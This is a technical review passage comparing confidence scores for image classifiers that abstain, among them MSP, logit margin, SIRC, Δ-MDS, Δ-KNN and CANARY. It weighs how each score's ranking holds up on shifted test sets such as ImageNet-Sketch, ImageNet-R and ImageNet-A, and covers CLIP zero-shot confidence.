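Researchers developed most feature distances to detect images from classes outside the training set. Such a detector should give a high score to any image from a known class, even a tiger that the network misclassifies as a zebra. Xia and Bouganis point out in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that a detector can therefore improve at this task by raising the scores of these misclassified images, which makes it worse at abstention.

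They measured both abilities on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nine collections of images from unknown classes. The table shows AUROC, treating the network's correct answers as the group that should score high.

| Score | Correct answers against mistakes | Correct answers against unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM (energy combined with a feature residual) | 0.806 | 0.923 |
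| Sum of the absolute feature values | 0.481 | 0.782 |
| Feature residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 |

Energy and ViM are slightly better than MSP at rejecting unknown classes but much worse at rejecting mistakes. The last two scores do no better than chance on mistakes.

The usual benchmarks do not reveal this weakness. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that methods for detecting unknown classes are often presented as ways to catch a classifier's failures, but are then tested on how well they identify outliers, whether or not the classifier was right. When they compared scores by how well each detected the classifier's failures, across corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and unknown classes, plain MSP performed best overall.

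The distances also did worse than MSP under covariate shift. Shin and Kim averaged AUROC over the ImageNet-C corruptions, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. For ViT-B/16, MSP got 0.854, nearest-neighbour distance 0.494 and Mahalanobis distance 0.423. Mahalanobis distance's AUROC was below 0.5 because misclassified images tended to lie closer to a class average than correctly classified ones. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance did far better, at 0.807, but still trailed MSP's 0.853.

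Carelessly combining a distance with a good score can also make the score worse. *ShiftGuard* describes a logistic regression that predicted a small network's mistakes on CIFAR-10. With MSP and entropy as inputs, its AUROC was 0.9235. Adding a third input, the distance to the predicted class's average, lowered this to 0.8814. The regression had only 76 mistakes to learn from, and it was fitted to estimate error probabilities rather than to rank predictions. The experiment covers one training run and no shifted images, so it supports little beyond a warning about careless weighting.

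### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed a safer combination, the Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC. It starts from MSP and lowers the confidence of images with an unusually low feature score $S$. This second score can be the sum of the absolute feature values, or the negative length of the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. If $S$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the training images, the default version is

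$$C = -(1-\text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-(S-\mu+3\sigma)/\sigma}\right)$$

The second bracket is 1.05 for an image with an average $S$, so SIRC ranks ordinary images almost exactly as MSP does. The bracket rises to 8.4 when $S$ is five standard deviations below average, so an image with an MSP of 0.9 ranks the same as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.20.

SIRC barely affects very confident answers because the two brackets are multiplied together. An image with an MSP of 0.999 and the same unusual features ranks equal to an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.992. SIRC is therefore poorly suited to catching the most confident mistakes, which do the most damage at low coverage.

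On the 200-class ResNet-50, SIRC with the residual raised the AUROC against unknown classes from 0.910 to 0.926 and left the AUROC against mistakes at 0.904. SIRC assumes that $S$ separates known from unknown classes but carries no information about which answers are right. This is suitable for detecting unknown classes, but SIRC would also lower the confidence score of a correctly classified sketch with unusual features. In Shin and Kim's tests under covariate shift, the residual version was slightly better than MSP on average for ResNet-50 (0.841 vs. 0.839) and slightly worse for ViT-B/16 (0.847 vs. 0.854).

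### The likelihood ratio as the ideal score

Heng and Soh started from a question about statistics. If all the images that a classifier gets right form one population and all those it gets wrong form another, what is the best way to decide which population a new image belongs to? The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, answers this. Let $p_c(x)$ be how common image $x$ is among the correct predictions and $p_w(x)$ how common it is among the wrong ones. For any share of correct answers that a user is willing to reject, accepting the images with the highest ratio

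$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

lets through the smallest possible share of wrong answers. The logarithm of the ratio gives the same order, so it is equally good.

Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the chance $q(x)$ that the prediction is right. With overall accuracy $\pi$,

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

The factor with $\pi$ is the same for every image, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by the chance of being right, which is the ideal order under Chow's rule. The new account adds a second way to estimate this order, because $p_c$ and $p_w$ can be estimated from the features without relying on the softmax probabilities.

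It also explains why a plain distance is a poor score. Here is an invented classifier that is 80% accurate:

| Kind of image | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Ratio | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neat sketches | 1% | 0.2% | 5.0 | 95% |
| Clear photographs | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 93% |
| Cluttered photographs | 29% | 79.8% | 0.36 | 59% |

Although the sketches are rare, the ratio accepts them first because they are even rarer among the classifier's mistakes than among its correct predictions. A score based on distance from typical images would reject them first.

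The exact ratio would also rank sketches perfectly, but it is unknown in practice. Heng and Soh define the two populations to include any image the classifier is given, shifted or not. Their methods estimate both populations from training images alone, so the estimate for a sketch unlike any training image is an extrapolation.

### Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN

Both of their feature scores begin by running the classifier on labelled training images and sorting the feature vectors into those of correct and those of wrong predictions. Δ-MDS then computes a Mahalanobis distance to each group, with separate class averages and a separate covariance matrix:

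$$s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}} = M^2_{w}(h) - M^2_{c}(h)$$

The score is high when an image's features lie closer to those of correctly classified images than to those of misclassified ones. If the features in each group follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of each group's density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ plus a constant, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the group's mean. The score then equals $2\ln(p_c/p_w)$ plus a constant, where $p_c$ and $p_w$ are the densities of the correct and wrong groups, so it is optimal for separating the two.

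That proof treats each group as a single normal distribution, whereas the method uses the nearest of 1,000 class averages in each group. The two agree approximately if the classes are well separated. Such separation is plausible for correct predictions but less so for wrong ones, which the method averages by true class. For example, photographs of tigers that the network called zebras, cats and sofas all go into one average.

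Δ-KNN uses nearest neighbours instead. Let $u$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest correct prediction and $v$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest wrong one. If $k$ of the $N_c$ correct predictions lie within a distance $u$ in $d$ dimensions, the density there is roughly $k/(N_c V_d u^d)$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The same formula with $N_w$ and $v$ gives the density of wrong predictions. In the ratio, $k$ and $V_d$ cancel, which leaves

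$$\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{p_c}{p_w} \approx \ln v - \ln u + \text{constant}, \qquad s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}} = \ln v - \ln u$$

An ordinary photograph with $u = 0.60$ and $v = 0.75$ scores 0.22, and so does a sketch with both distances doubled, to $u = 1.20$ and $v = 1.50$. Plain nearest-neighbour distance would reject the sketch just because it is unfamiliar.

The optimality proof for Δ-KNN does not assume normal distributions, but it requires both groups to grow without bound, $k$ to grow while becoming a vanishing fraction of each group, and both densities to stay above some positive minimum. Real feature spaces are far from that limit. In 768 dimensions, a 1% change in distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about 2,000. The ordering may still be useful, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will be. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log-distances to the nearest 25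 or so neighbours, which is less noisy than using the $k$-th distance alone.

### Adding the logit margin

The third method adds the logit margin to either feature score, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$s(x) = s_{\Delta}(x) + \lambda\,\big(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}\big)$$

The margin has an optimality claim of its own. MSP is optimal if it equals each image's chance of being right, and the margin is related to it by

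$$z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \ln\frac{p_{(1)}}{1-p_{(1)}} + \ln\Big(1+\frac{L}{p_{(2)}}\Big)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the top two probabilities and $L$ is the total of the others. The first term gives the ideal order. The second is harmless only if $L$ is much smaller than $p_{(2)}$. For two images with the same 0.60 chance of being right, it is 0.05 if a single rival has 0.38 and 2.3 if ten rivals have 0.04 each, so the margin overrates images with many weak rivals, like image B earlier. Heng and Soh support the assumption with the high top-five accuracy of modern networks, but this shows only that the true class is usually among the top five. The third, fourth and fifth classes could still hold a lot of probability.

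The claim is weaker still for the sum. Adding two log-ratios multiplies the two likelihood ratios, and the product is optimal only if the true densities have that product form. Classifier training does not ensure that they do. If both scores already ranked the images perfectly, they would agree, and adding them would not change the ranking. Adding them can help in practice if they make different errors, which only experiments can establish.

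Heng and Soh chose $\lambda$ so that neither part dominates the other. For EVA, a large vision transformer, they set $\lambda$ to 1,000 with Δ-MDS and 0.5 with Δ-KNN, because the two scores have very different ranges.

### How many labels the Δ-scores need

None of these methods needs labelled images from the shifted set, but they do need labelled training images, including enough that the classifier gets wrong. A network that has nearly memorised its training set might not make enough errors. Heng and Soh repeated their clean ImageNet test on CLIP with smaller and smaller fractions of the labelled data. The table shows NAURC, where lower is better. The logit margin alone gets 0.246.

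| Labelled training images used | Δ-MDS plus margin | Δ-KNN plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.197 | 0.187 |
| 10% | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| 1% | 0.638 | 0.229 |
| 0.1% (about one per class) | cannot be computed | 0.245 |

Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN both need only 10% of the labels. With 1%, Δ-MDS has too few images to estimate its class averages and performs much worse than the margin alone, while Δ-KNN still helps a little.

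### CANARY step by step

Shin and Kim built CANARY to supplement MSP with only the information MSP lacks. It works on a trained network without modifying it and has four steps.

1. **Remove the main feature directions.** Find the 512 directions along which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and subtract them. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector and the columns of $V$ are those directions, the residual is $r = (I - VV^{\top})(h-\mu)$. For ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions.
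2. **Measure distance within the predicted class.** If the network predicts "tiger", compute the distance from the image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of tigers.
3. **Convert to percentiles.** Let $s_r$ be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and $s_m$ the share with an MSP no higher than this image's. Both now run from 0 to 1, and low values are suspicious.
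4. **Combine.** The final score is $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$. The weight $w$ is the value that gives the best AUROC on clean validation images, averaged over five random splits.

The weight $w$ strongly affects how much unusual features lower an image's rank. Suppose an image has an MSP percentile of 0.60 but a residual percentile of 0.01, so its features are very unusual for the predicted class. With $w = 0.95$, the value for ViT-B/16, it ranks the same as an image with a residual percentile of 0.50 and an MSP percentile of 0.49. With $w = 0.70$, the value for EfficientNet-B4, it ranks the same as an image with a residual percentile of 0.50 and an MSP percentile of only 0.11.

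Under heavy shift, a sketch can lie further from its predicted class than every correctly classified validation image. Its $s_r$ is then zero, and the logarithm is minus infinity. Any implementation must therefore set a minimum value for $s_r$, and the scores of images at that minimum differ only through their MSP.

The method needs little storage and computation. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image takes about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card.

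### Which steps matter

Shin and Kim tested the components separately. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the residual score's AUROC by 5.6 points when that score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP. Their explanation is that distance to the predicted class mostly measures how clearly the image belongs to that class, which MSP already reflects. The choice still mattered on ImageNet-A, where adding the distance to the whole training set made ViT-B/16 perform worse than it did with MSP alone, while adding the within-class distance helped every network.

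They also argue that a feature distance can add to MSP only after the main directions are removed. Their own measurements don't support this well. For Swin-B, another vision transformer, they varied the number of removed directions from 512 down to 0, and the combined AUROC changed by less than 0.001. CANARY's average gain on that network is 0.0079, so nearly all of it remains when no directions are removed. Removing them saves storage, but the improvement seems to come from the within-class distance and the careful weighting.

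### Gains on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

CANARY matches or beats MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 comparisons, and on AUROC in 379. The comparisons cover five networks, each tested on 77 test sets. Of those sets, 75 are ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severities, and the other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. So 375 of the 385 comparisons use artificially corrupted versions of the same 50,000 photographs, and they are far from independent. The other ten are more informative, and CANARY improved on MSP in all ten by both measures.

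Shin and Kim also tested ObjectNet, 16,825 photographs collected independently of ImageNet. The table gives MSP's AUROC, with CANARY's gain in brackets.

| Network | Clean images, MSP only | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.684 (+0.002) | 0.827 (+0.002) | 0.822 (+0.000) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.554 (+0.002) | 0.824 (+0.006) | 0.810 (+0.002) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.698 (+0.014) | 0.837 (+0.015) | 0.818 (+0.008) |
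| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.669 (+0.011) | 0.820 (+0.019) | 0.794 (+0.015) |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.624 (+0.016) | 0.813 (+0.028) | 0.802 (+0.017) |

If the predictions stay the same, excess AURC falls by the same amount as the selective risk averaged over all coverages. On ImageNet-R, this average fell by 3.2 percentage points for EfficientNet-B4, which is a useful improvement, but by only 0.1 points for ViT-B/16, which few users would notice.

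The losses are also tiny. In the worst of the 385 cells, CANARY's AUROC was 0.0002 below MSP's. On the larger ViT-L/16, which is not among the five networks, CANARY lost in 11 of 77 cells, by at most 0.0005. "Almost never noticeably worse than MSP" is therefore a fair description. The design partly explains this, since a weight of 0.95 keeps the score close to MSP.

### Smaller gains where MSP is already good

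The table lists the networks from the best MSP performance on clean images to the worst, and the gains on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet grow in the same order. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law. It means a user can predict the likely benefit using only clean images. They checked it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that had the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. The version with a clean AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 points on average under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.42.

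This rules out the network's design as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of MSP's quality, because fine-tuning also changes the features. The law is also only a rough trend, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that they observed it over nine networks and did not derive it.

CANARY misses some mistakes because of its second step. If the network predicts "zebra" for a shifted image of a tiger, and the image's features are typical of a correctly classified zebra, the distance is small and CANARY treats the prediction as normal.

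### CANARY against other scores

CANARY was the best of 20 scores in 308 of 385 comparisons, but most of those wins were on corrupted images. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, it had the highest AUROC in only three of the 15 comparisons across five networks. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, a score that uses the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on every network. With ViT-B/16, fDBD's AUROC was 0.856 and CANARY's was 0.829.

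The same fDBD score averaged 0.815 for ViT-B/16 over all 77 test sets, well below MSP's 0.854. A user who expects only artistic renditions might prefer fDBD, but CANARY is the safer choice when the kind of shift is unknown.

The 19 methods compared with CANARY include the maximum logit and energy, but not the logit margin, the normalised logit or either Δ-score. This omission matters because Cattelan and Silva's logit-based fixes, like CANARY, help most where MSP performs poorly. The logits alone might therefore provide some of CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4, without stored features. One could measure how much the features still add by replacing MSP with the normalised logit in CANARY's last two steps and choosing the weight again.

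## Checking whether the best score on clean images stays best

Heng and Soh compared the logit margin, the Δ-scores and several older scores on both clean and shifted images. Their tables let us check whether the best score on clean images is also the best on sketches or cartoons.

### How to run the check

1. Fix the classifier and the list of classes it chooses from, so that every score judges the same predictions.
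2. Set every adjustable number, such as a temperature or the weight between two scores, on clean images, and leave it alone afterwards.
3. Compute all the scores on clean images, on the shifted images alone, and on the mix expected in use.
4. Rank the scores by AURC on each set and see which pairs change places.
5. Resample the images a few thousand times and recompute the difference between two scores each time. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

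Both scores' AURCs need to come from the same resample, because a resample with many hard images raises both AURCs, and most of that effect cancels in the difference.

We can conclude that two scores have changed places only if the interval for their difference lies on one side of zero for clean images and on the other side for shifted ones. If either interval includes zero, it is unclear whether they have. It also helps to decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter. Movahhedrad and colleagues, who used 2,000 resamples, counted a reversal as material only if it reached 0.01 AUROC.

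Comparing many scores at once produces false positives. Eleven scores form 55 pairs, and with 95% intervals two or three pairs would appear to differ even if all the scores were equally good. One remedy is to use stricter intervals that cover all the comparisons together, as *ShiftGuard* does for 315 decision rules fixed in advance. Another is to identify a group of top scores instead of a single winner. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares, 2025) uses a Friedman test, which ranks the scores within each experiment and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected from chance. Conover's follow-up test then identifies the group of top scores whose differences are not statistically significant.

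### What the columns contain

Heng and Soh used a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the "giant" version of EVA, and DFN CLIP, a CLIP model trained on automatically filtered web images. The figures below come from the March 2026 version of their paper.

Every shifted column mixes shifted images with clean ones, following Liang and colleagues, so "with Sketch" means photographs and sketches together. If the full sets were pooled, the Sketch column is half sketches, but the V2 column is only one-sixth V2 images.

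CLIP can classify images using any list of class names, and for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A it used only the classes in those sets. Its scores can therefore be compared within a column but not across columns. With MSP, for example, CLIP's AURC is 9.08 on clean images and only 2.00 when the renditions are added. The error rate, calculated from AURC and NAURC, is about 16% in the clean column and 5% in the ImageNet-R column. The shorter list made the task easier, so the lower AURC isn't evidence that MSP works better on renditions.

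The tables give AURC times 100, where lower is better.

| Score | ResNet-50, clean | with V2 | with Sketch | EVA, clean | with V2 | with Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.67 | 10.32 | 23.4 | 3.32 | 3.85 | 8.15 |
| Logit margin | 8.61 | 9.14 | 24.5 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 5.90 |
| Maximum logit | 12.7 | 13.5 | 25.3 | 4.53 | 5.16 | 10.3 |
| Energy | 16.3 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 6.82 | 7.58 | 14.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.2 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 4.01 | 4.32 | 7.26 |
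| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28.8 | 30.4 | 40.2 | 4.00 | 4.31 | 7.15 |
| SIRC | 18.9 | 19.6 | 46.2 | 3.68 | 4.23 | 8.71 |
| Δ-MDS | 13.0 | 13.7 | 30.3 | 2.56 | 2.90 | 5.76 |
| Δ-KNN | 15.3 | 16.2 | 36.0 | 2.60 | 2.99 | 5.91 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 8.33 | 8.86 | 24.1 | 2.26 | 2.61 | 5.45 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 8.48 | 9.02 | 24.3 | 2.31 | 2.69 | 5.63 |

| Score | CLIP, clean | with V2 | with Sketch | with R (fewer classes) | with A (fewer classes) |
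|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.08 | 9.39 | 12.3 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 5.27 | 6.84 | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| Maximum logit | 9.08 | 9.35 | 12.3 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| Energy | 14.2 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 5.81 | 12.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.3 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 3.41 | 3.21 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 10.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| SIRC | 16.3 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 3.90 | 8.48 |
| Δ-MDS | 5.00 | 5.43 | 8.28 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
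| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 4.99 | 7.55 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 4.13 | 4.52 | 6.27 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 3.98 | 4.36 | 6.13 | 0.77 | 1.45 |

SIRC's place in these tables is weak evidence against the method. SIRC should rank ordinary images almost exactly as MSP does, yet its AURC for ResNet-50 on clean images is nearly twice MSP's. Shin and Kim ran the same version of SIRC on a different ResNet-50, and its AUROC stayed within 0.003 of MSP's on every group of shifted images. The AURC gap may therefore come from a difference in implementation.

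### Where the order holds

Counting the pairs of scores that change places between the clean column and each shifted column gives a simple summary.

| Classifier | with V2 | with Sketch | with R | with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 of 55 | 7 of 55 | not tested | not tested |
| EVA | 0 of 55 | 5 of 55 | not tested | not tested |
| CLIP | 0 of 55 | 2 of 55 | 4 of 55 | 5 of 55 |

The order of the scores does not change on V2. The margin beats MSP for all three classifiers, by 9.14 to 10.32 for ResNet-50, 2.72 to 3.85 for EVA and 5.27 to 9.39 for CLIP. This is weak evidence, because five-sixths of the images in the V2 column are clean, so it will nearly always repeat the clean order. Cattelan and Silva provide better evidence, since they tested on V2 by itself and found that their repaired scores kept their advantage over MSP.

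Energy is a poor choice almost everywhere. It does worse than MSP, the margin and the maximum logit in every column, and for EVA and CLIP it is last or second to last in every column. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, CLIP's NAURC with energy is 1.06 and 1.20, worse than a random ordering. Energy ranks higher on ResNet-50, but only because several feature scores do so badly there.

The best score on clean images is also best in seven of the eight shifted columns, all except ResNet-50 on sketches. In those seven, the best score is always a feature score combined with the margin, using one fixed weight per classifier: Δ-MDS plus margin for EVA, and Δ-KNN plus margin for CLIP.

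### Where the order changes

With ResNet-50 on clean images, margin scores 8.61 and MSP 9.67, where lower is better. With sketches added, MSP does better than margin, at 23.4 against 24.5. It also beats every score that Heng and Soh propose, the closest being Δ-MDS plus margin at 24.1. Their two combined scores do outperform all baselines on clean images, with V2 added, with ImageNet-C added, and on average across the columns, where the better one gets 15.8 and MSP 16.5. But Heng and Soh write in the caption to these results that their methods outperform all baselines, which is false for Sketch, the furthest shift from photographs among the four columns for this network.

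For CLIP, Δ-KNN scores better than the margin on clean images, 4.60 against 4.83 (lower is better). It scores worse with ImageNet-R, 1.42 against 0.81, and with ImageNet-A, 1.99 against 1.59. The shorter class lists for these two datasets could explain part of the reversal, and there is no clean column with the same lists to check this. But the Sketch column uses all 1,000 classes and shows the same reversal, 7.55 against 6.84, so a change of images can reverse the ranking without a change of classes.

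Δ-MDS falls further, from an AURC little more than half of MSP's on clean images to one slightly worse than MSP's with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Artificial corruption doesn't have the same effect. With ImageNet-C at its highest severity, Δ-KNN still beats the margin (12.1 to 12.6) and Δ-MDS still beats MSP. A user would therefore learn little about how the order changes for drawings by checking it on noisy and blurred photographs.

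On EVA, the ranking reverses the other way. Δ-MDS is worse than the margin on clean images (2.56 against 2.33, where lower is better) but better with sketches (5.76 against 5.90). Plain distances improve more relative to their competitors. Nearest-neighbour distance is well behind MSP on clean images (4.00 against 3.32) but well ahead with sketches (7.15 against 8.15).

Heng and Soh's tables have no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests which of these reversals are real. If the weight AURC gives an error typically differs by 0.4 between two scores, which is a guess, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.11 for EVA and ±0.18 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch. ResNet-50's gap of 1.1 between MSP and the margin is far outside its interval, and CLIP's gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are also large enough to be reliable. EVA's gap of 0.14 between Δ-MDS and the margin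 is only just outside its interval, so it is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### Why adding sketches improves ResNet-50's NAURC

Sketches are much harder than photographs for ResNet-50, yet its NAURC under MSP improves from 0.248 on clean images to 0.196 when sketches are added. Taken at face value, this means MSP orders the predictions better with sketches included.

The likely cause is pooling. This is an inference, because the published results do not separate the sketches from the photographs. The AURC and NAURC figures imply an error rate of about 27% on the clean images and 52% on the pool, and therefore about 77% on the sketches alone if the two halves are equal in size. Pairing every right answer in the pool with every wrong one then gives this breakdown:

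| Right answer | Wrong answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Sketch | 56% |
| Photograph | Photograph | 20% |
| Sketch | Sketch | 18% |
| Sketch | Photograph | 6% |

More than half of the pairs consist of a correctly classified photograph and a misclassified sketch. A score orders most of these pairs correctly just by being generally lower on sketches.

Two other explanations fit less well. One is that NAURC drifts upwards with the error rate even when a score's sorting ability stays the same, but that would have made the pooled figure worse. The other is that MSP might be better at ordering sketches than photographs. This has not been measured directly for this network, but Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 results suggest the opposite, since its AUROC under MSP fell from 0.876 on clean images to 0.824 on ImageNet-R alone.

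EVA's results also fit the pooling explanation. The model gets only about 30% of the sketches wrong, so giving sketches lower confidence as a group helps much less, and its NAURC under MSP rises from 0.256 to 0.319.

Adding sketches does not improve the margin's NAURC on ResNet-50, which rises from 0.201 to 0.225. A possible reason is that having many low-scoring classes lowers MSP but not the margin. If an unfamiliar drawing makes the network spread its probability over many classes, MSP will rank drawings lower, but the margin won't.

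The reversal may occur mostly because MSP separates sketches from clean images better than the margin does. That helps in a mixed stream but would not help on sketches alone, where the margin could still be the better score. Computing both AUROCs on only sketches would show whether it is.

### Evidence from pure test sets

Shin and Kim report 20 scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A without any clean images mixed in. The table gives AUROC, where higher is better, for MSP, energy, nearest-neighbour distance and the boundary-distance score fDBD.

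| Network | R: MSP | R: energy | R: nearest neighbour | R: fDBD | A: MSP | A: energy | A: nearest neighbour | A: fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.534 | 0.856 | 0.684 | 0.614 | 0.481 | 0.699 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.625 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 0.517 | 0.464 | 0.552 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.837 | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.698 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.716 |
| Swin-B | 0.820 | 0.706 | 0.825 | 0.853 | 0.669 | 0.539 | 0.633 | 0.677 |
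| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.813 | 0.651 | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.624 | 0.542 | 0.605 | 0.637 |

Energy trails MSP in all ten comparisons, so its weakness in the mixed sets is not a side effect of pooling.

Reversals also happen without pooling. On ImageNet-C, fDBD does worse than MSP for all five networks in all four families of corruption. It does better than MSP for all five networks on ImageNet-R, and for all but ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 gets so few ImageNet-A images right that no score does much better than chance.

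How well nearest-neighbour distance works depends heavily on the network. On ImageNet-R, it slightly outperforms MSP for three networks but is nearly useless for ViT-B/16. For ConvNeXt-B, the comparison also depends on the metric, since nearest-neighbour distance has the higher AUROC but MSP has the lower excess AURC (0.109 against 0.116).

Fewer papers report results on Sketch alone. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports AURC and AUROC separately for all four variants. Those results are for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, so they don't show what happens to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

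Another reversal that doesn't generalise involves a different kind of score. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, alter each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or some blur, and measure how stable the prediction and its confidence are. On clean images, this score did worse than MSP in every family of models. For convolutional networks that they did not retrain, its AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They explain this by proving that a small change to the image can alter the predicted class only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the change in the logits. The margin therefore already contains most of what the extra runs could reveal.

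Kalita and Singh found that the consistency score beat the margin on small photographs with added noise, but not on kinds of shift they had not used in fitting. They also cite a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no single score was consistently best.

Claros-Olivares also found that the best score depends on the kind and strength of shift, though that study mainly concerns images from unknown classes. Simple probability-based scores were best at catching ordinary mistakes. For convolutional networks, margin-based scores performed best when the unknown classes were close to the known ones, and scores based on feature geometry became competitive as the shift grew. The best scores were different for fine-tuned vision transformers.

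### Choosing a score when the images will change

Results on clean images are useful for ruling out weak scores. Energy did poorly on clean images and on shifted ones, and no score far behind the leaders on clean images became the best in any of Heng and Soh's shifted columns for the four variants. But clean results can't be used to choose among closely matched top scores when the new images aren't photographs.

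A user can keep the score that did best on clean images if the new images are photographs of the same general kind, as in V2. For a large pretrained model such as EVA or CLIP, a Δ-score combined with the margin is the best-supported choice even for drawings, if labelled training images are available to compute it. The margin alone is a reasonable substitute, since it beat MSP in every column for both models.

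Choosing a score is hard for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, because MSP's AURC is 1.06 points worse than the margin's on clean images but 1.1 points better with sketches. Δ-MDS plus margin is a safer choice, since it is the best score on clean images and only 0.7 points worse than MSP with sketches.

A user can check whether the best score on clean images stays best by labelling some of the new images. Under the same rough assumption as before, 1,000 labelled images, half of them sketches, give an interval of about ±1.8 points, which is too wide to detect a gap of 1.1 points. About 3,000 would be enough. With fewer, a user can probably identify a bad score but not choose between two good ones.

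## Abstention with vision-language models such as CLIP

CLIP, one of the models in Heng and Soh's comparison, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and phrases into vectors of the same length. The original version learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Training made each image's vector more similar to the vector of its own text than to those of other texts. CLIP has no final layer trained for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so to classify a photograph, a user writes a description of every class, such as "a photo of a tiger", and CLIP picks the description whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

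Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If $c_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $k$, the probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is about 0.01. The values $c_k/\tau$ act as logits, so MSP, the logit margin and the other logit-based scores all work for CLIP.

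### How the class list, wording and temperature change the score

The user supplies the class list, and changing it can change the confidence score even if the image and network stay the same. Suppose a picture of a tiger has a logit of 30 for "tiger" and 27 for "zebra", and the other classes are far behind. MSP is 0.95 and the margin is 3. If the list also contains "Bengal tiger", with a logit of 30, MSP falls to 0.49 and the margin to 0. A threshold is therefore valid only for the class list it was set with, which matters for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A because each uses its own list of 200 classes.

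Small changes in wording can also affect calibration. *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) compared the single phrase "a photo of a" with the average of four similar phrases, such as "a picture of the". On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy stayed at 46%, but expected calibration error rose from 5.0 to 9.7 percentage points. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

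Heng and Soh put "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo of a" before each class name when computing their confidence scores. They reasoned that CLIP should be less confident on sketches and corrupted images, where it makes more mistakes, and found that this wording helped slightly.

The wording may not lower confidence on sketches, because MSP and the margin fall only if it narrows the gaps between the class logits. If a sketch fits all 1,000 descriptions worse by the same amount, every logit falls equally and both scores stay the same. Lower confidence on sketches as a group would help on the mixed test sets that Heng and Soh used, but it would not separate right from wrong answers on sketches alone.

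The temperature $\tau$ affects how to read Heng and Soh's CLIP results. Their tables use the name MSP for Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which is also the top softmax probability but normally uses $\tau = 1$. Suppose the top two similarities are 0.30 and 0.27 and the other 998 are all 0.20. At $\tau = 0.01$, the top class gets a probability of 0.91. At $\tau = 1$, it gets 0.0011, barely more than an equal share, and the 998 implausible classes almost entirely determine the score.

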